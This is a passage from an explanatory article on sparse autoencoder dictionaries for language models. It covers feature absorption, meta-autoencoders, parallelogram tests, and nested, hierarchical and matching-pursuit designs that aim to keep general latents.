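The same calculation predicts that attribute latents give a lower loss than combination latents once about 22 per cent of inputs contain only one attribute, because a combination latent fits plain red badly. In the bottom row, where the figure was 75 per cent, the average loss was 0.63 for attributes and 0.77 for combinations, so the remaining failures there seem to come from training rather than from the objective. One commenter noticed a similar problem in the experiment with equal strengths, where few of the autoencoders came close to the best solution to their objective. With so few dimensions and latents, training may easily get stuck. The experiment shows that the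 penalty can hide attributes, but not how often this happens in a language model.

### Parents that fall silent

A specific concept never occurs without the general concept it belongs to, and this causes a different distortion. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms of it. In feature splitting, a general latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent fires for them instead.

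Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a simulation with four features in perpendicular directions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was also present. After this change, the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the parent and child directions.

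The reconstruction is still perfect, so the change can't be detected from it, but the penalty is lower, as Chanin and colleagues prove. In the simulation, the parent was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the child in 5 per cent, so the average penalty per input with separate latents was 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. After absorption, the child's inputs activate one latent instead of two, and the penalty falls to 0.25 if the child's latent can have a direction of length √2. If all directions must have length 1, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, which is still lower than with separate latents.

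Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child occurred without its parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's latent still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent fired at about 0.2 on such inputs. BatchTopK autoencoders, which have no penalty on summed activation, also showed absorption.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using spelling, because a word's first letter is easy to check. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seemed to track words beginning with S. It didn't fire for "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The cosine between the "short" latent's direction and a linear probe for initial S was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as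 strongly as the main latent does when active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

They then switched off the "short" latent while the model was naming the word's first letter, and the score for S dropped sharply relative to the other letters. When they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the network uses the same direction for initial S in "short" as in other words, and that this reuse is hidden in the dictionary.

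The same thing can happen to meanings. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents included one that fired for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired for "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. Someone who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't group Lily with other girls.

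Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is on words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these words for which the letter's own latents do not activate and a more specific latent represents the letter instead. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents, about 40 of which are active per token.

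A rate of nearly a half may not be typical of other attributes, because many words are common enough to have their own latent, which can fire in place of a letter latent. On the other hand, the measure misses partial absorption and cases where several specific latents together replace the letter latent.

### Taking latents apart

If a latent stands for a combination, its direction should be a sum of simpler directions. A meta-autoencoder is trained on the latents' directions to find these simpler ones, which form a second, smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues developed this method, which some of them had introduced in 2024. They applied it to 49,152 latents from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The second dictionary had 2,304 "meta-latents", about four of which were active for each latent.

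The latent for "Albert Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for "Android" broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that these breakdowns were informative, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The test is fairly easy, since one distinctive meta-latent can be enough to rule out four random alternatives.

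The meta-latents explained 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. As a rough comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5 per cent of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, although a dictionary fitted to such vectors would do somewhat better. So the latents share parts, but almost half of the variance is unexplained, and some of it may distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists.

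Large dictionaries recombine what smaller ones contain, but they also add new information. Leask and colleagues added latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to a dictionary of 768, one at a time. A latent that closely resembled an existing one usually increased the reconstruction error, because the same information was then counted twice. Another 657 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every existing latent. Adding these tended to reduce the error, so they supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked.

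The small dictionary is therefore incomplete, and many latents in large dictionaries can be split further. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible units, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether such a set exists. The meta-autoencoder can't settle the question, because someone has to choose its size too. It is also trained to use few active units, so its meta-latents could be combinations of attributes.

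A network may have preferred parts even when its dictionaries differ. In the "short" example, the model's answer depended on the S direction regardless of which latent contained it. Interventions like this give information about the network that the dictionary alone can't.

### Parallelograms among latents

If the direction of each combination latent is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, the directions for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle should also form a parallelogram, like the word vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman".

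Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for parallelograms among the latents of Gemma 2 2B. They calculated the differences between pairs of directions and grouped similar differences, but found mostly noise.

Li and colleagues then examined the model's own activations for words with known relations, such as Austria and Vienna, or Switzerland and Bern. These did not form good parallelograms either, partly because word length accounted for the most variation in the earliest layer, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. When they used linear discriminant analysis to keep the dimensions that best separate one type of relation from another, the parallelograms became much clearer.

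This suggests that irrelevant variation can hide a consistent offset from country to capital. However, the method uses the known relations to find dimensions in which pairs of the same type agree, so some improvement is guaranteed. Testing it on word pairs that weren't used to choose the dimensions would better show how much of the improvement is real. The clearer parallelograms also come from activations, so the result for latents is still negative.

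That negative result has several possible explanations. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs, so a modest number of real families would be easy to miss. Also, a dictionary that had recovered the attributes would have no parallelograms of this kind. Its latents for red, blue, square and circle would be perpendicular, so "red" minus "blue" would not be parallel to "square" minus "circle".

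### Dictionaries that keep general latents

Researchers can also change how a dictionary learns, rather than repair it after training. The Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues trains several nested dictionaries at once. In their main experiment, the five dictionaries contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. Each dictionary reconstructs the activation on its own, and the training objective adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

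This makes absorption increase the reconstruction error. In the simulated hierarchy, suppose the parent's latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the child's does not. On an input with both features, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent fires, because only the child is missing, and 2 if it does not. Absorption now lowers the total loss only if λ is large.

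Nesting can also protect attributes that combine freely. If the smallest dictionary has eight latents, it can reconstruct all sixteen coloured shapes by learning the attributes, but at most half of them perfectly by learning combinations. Once the attribute latents have reconstructed an input, later latents have no error left to reduce. But if the smallest dictionary has sixteen latents, it again has room for every combination, and learning combinations requires fewer active latents per input. The protection therefore depends on dictionary sizes that researchers have to choose without knowing how many attributes there are.

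For Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 latents active per token, Bussmann and colleagues report these results.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to identify a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka latents also had less similar directions, as expected if fewer of them contained the same attribute. They were better for removing one concept without disturbing others. On almost all the measures, their performance held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, whereas other designs often got worse. However, their reconstruction was slightly less accurate, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

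*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general latents in nested autoencoders may differ between training runs and between levels of sparsity. The order of latents from general to specific is also weak evidence of a hierarchy in the network, because the training objective rewards that order whenever some features are more widely useful than others.

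Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the geometry of parents and children into the autoencoder. Each top-level latent, such as "dog", has a small dictionary of 16 or 64 "sublatents" for the variations within it, such as "corgi". The sublatents are confined to a few dimensions. At most one sublatent in each dictionary is active at a time, and only when its top-level latent is active. The "dog" latent therefore can't be inactive while its "corgi" sublatent is active, although another top-level latent could still absorb corgis.

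On the first-letter task, this design had less absorption than a standard TopK autoencoder, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. It also takes little compute, because the small dictionaries run only when their parents are active. One version reconstructed Gemma's activations about as well as a standard autoencoder that needed four times the compute.

Muchane and colleagues also tested whether latents carry over between languages, since standard dictionaries often have separate latents for, say, English and French full stops. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. Their results imply the following average numbers of shared latents.

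| Languages | Standard | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| English and German | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| French and Spanish | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Spanish and German | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The gain is consistent but modest, and English still shares fewer than half of its eight strongest latents with any of the other languages. Some latents remained hard to interpret. Muchane and colleagues also added a penalty meant to encourage reusable top-level latents, but they couldn't tell whether it worked, because they knew of no clear way to measure compositionality.

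A tree also suits some attributes better than others. "Corgi" fits under "dog", but "red" fits no better under "square" than under "circle". The autoencoder has to either give red its own top-level latent or repeat it as a sublatent of every shape, and repeating it would bring back separate units for red squares and red circles.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) change the encoder instead. A standard encoder computes every latent's activation directly from the input. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats with the remainder.

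Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "animal" along (1, 0) and one for what distinguishes dogs along (0, 1), and the input is (3, 2). The dot products are 3 and 2, so the encoder chooses "animal" and subtracts (3, 0). The remainder is (0, 2), which is exactly twice the dog latent. Each remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, so successive choices tend to be perpendicular too, as a parent concept and its variations are. Latents at the same level don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

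Costa and colleagues tested this on artificial hierarchies in which siblings had similar directions and different levels were perpendicular. Of the designs they tested, including Matryoshka, only matching pursuit preserved both properties. In models that handle both images and text, matching pursuit also found structure common to the two that standard autoencoders missed. Users can stop it after any number of steps without retraining, and each further step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. However, every step compares the part of the input not yet reconstructed with the whole dictionary, so choosing 40 latents takes about 40 comparisons, while a standard encoder needs one.

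The subtraction produces these right angles for any data, so they are not evidence of a hierarchy in the network. Combinations also keep their advantage under matching pursuit. If the dictionary also had a latent for whole dogs, along (3, 2), its dot product with the input would be 3.6. The encoder would choose it first, leaving nothing for the "animal" latent to reconstruct. A "red square" latent would likewise score 1.41, against 1 for "red". Whether the encoder uses separate attributes depends on which latents the dictionary learns, and artificial hierarchies don't test this for attributes that combine freely. A held-out combination test could do so by training the dictionary without any red squares and then checking whether it reconstructs one from its latents for "red" and "square".
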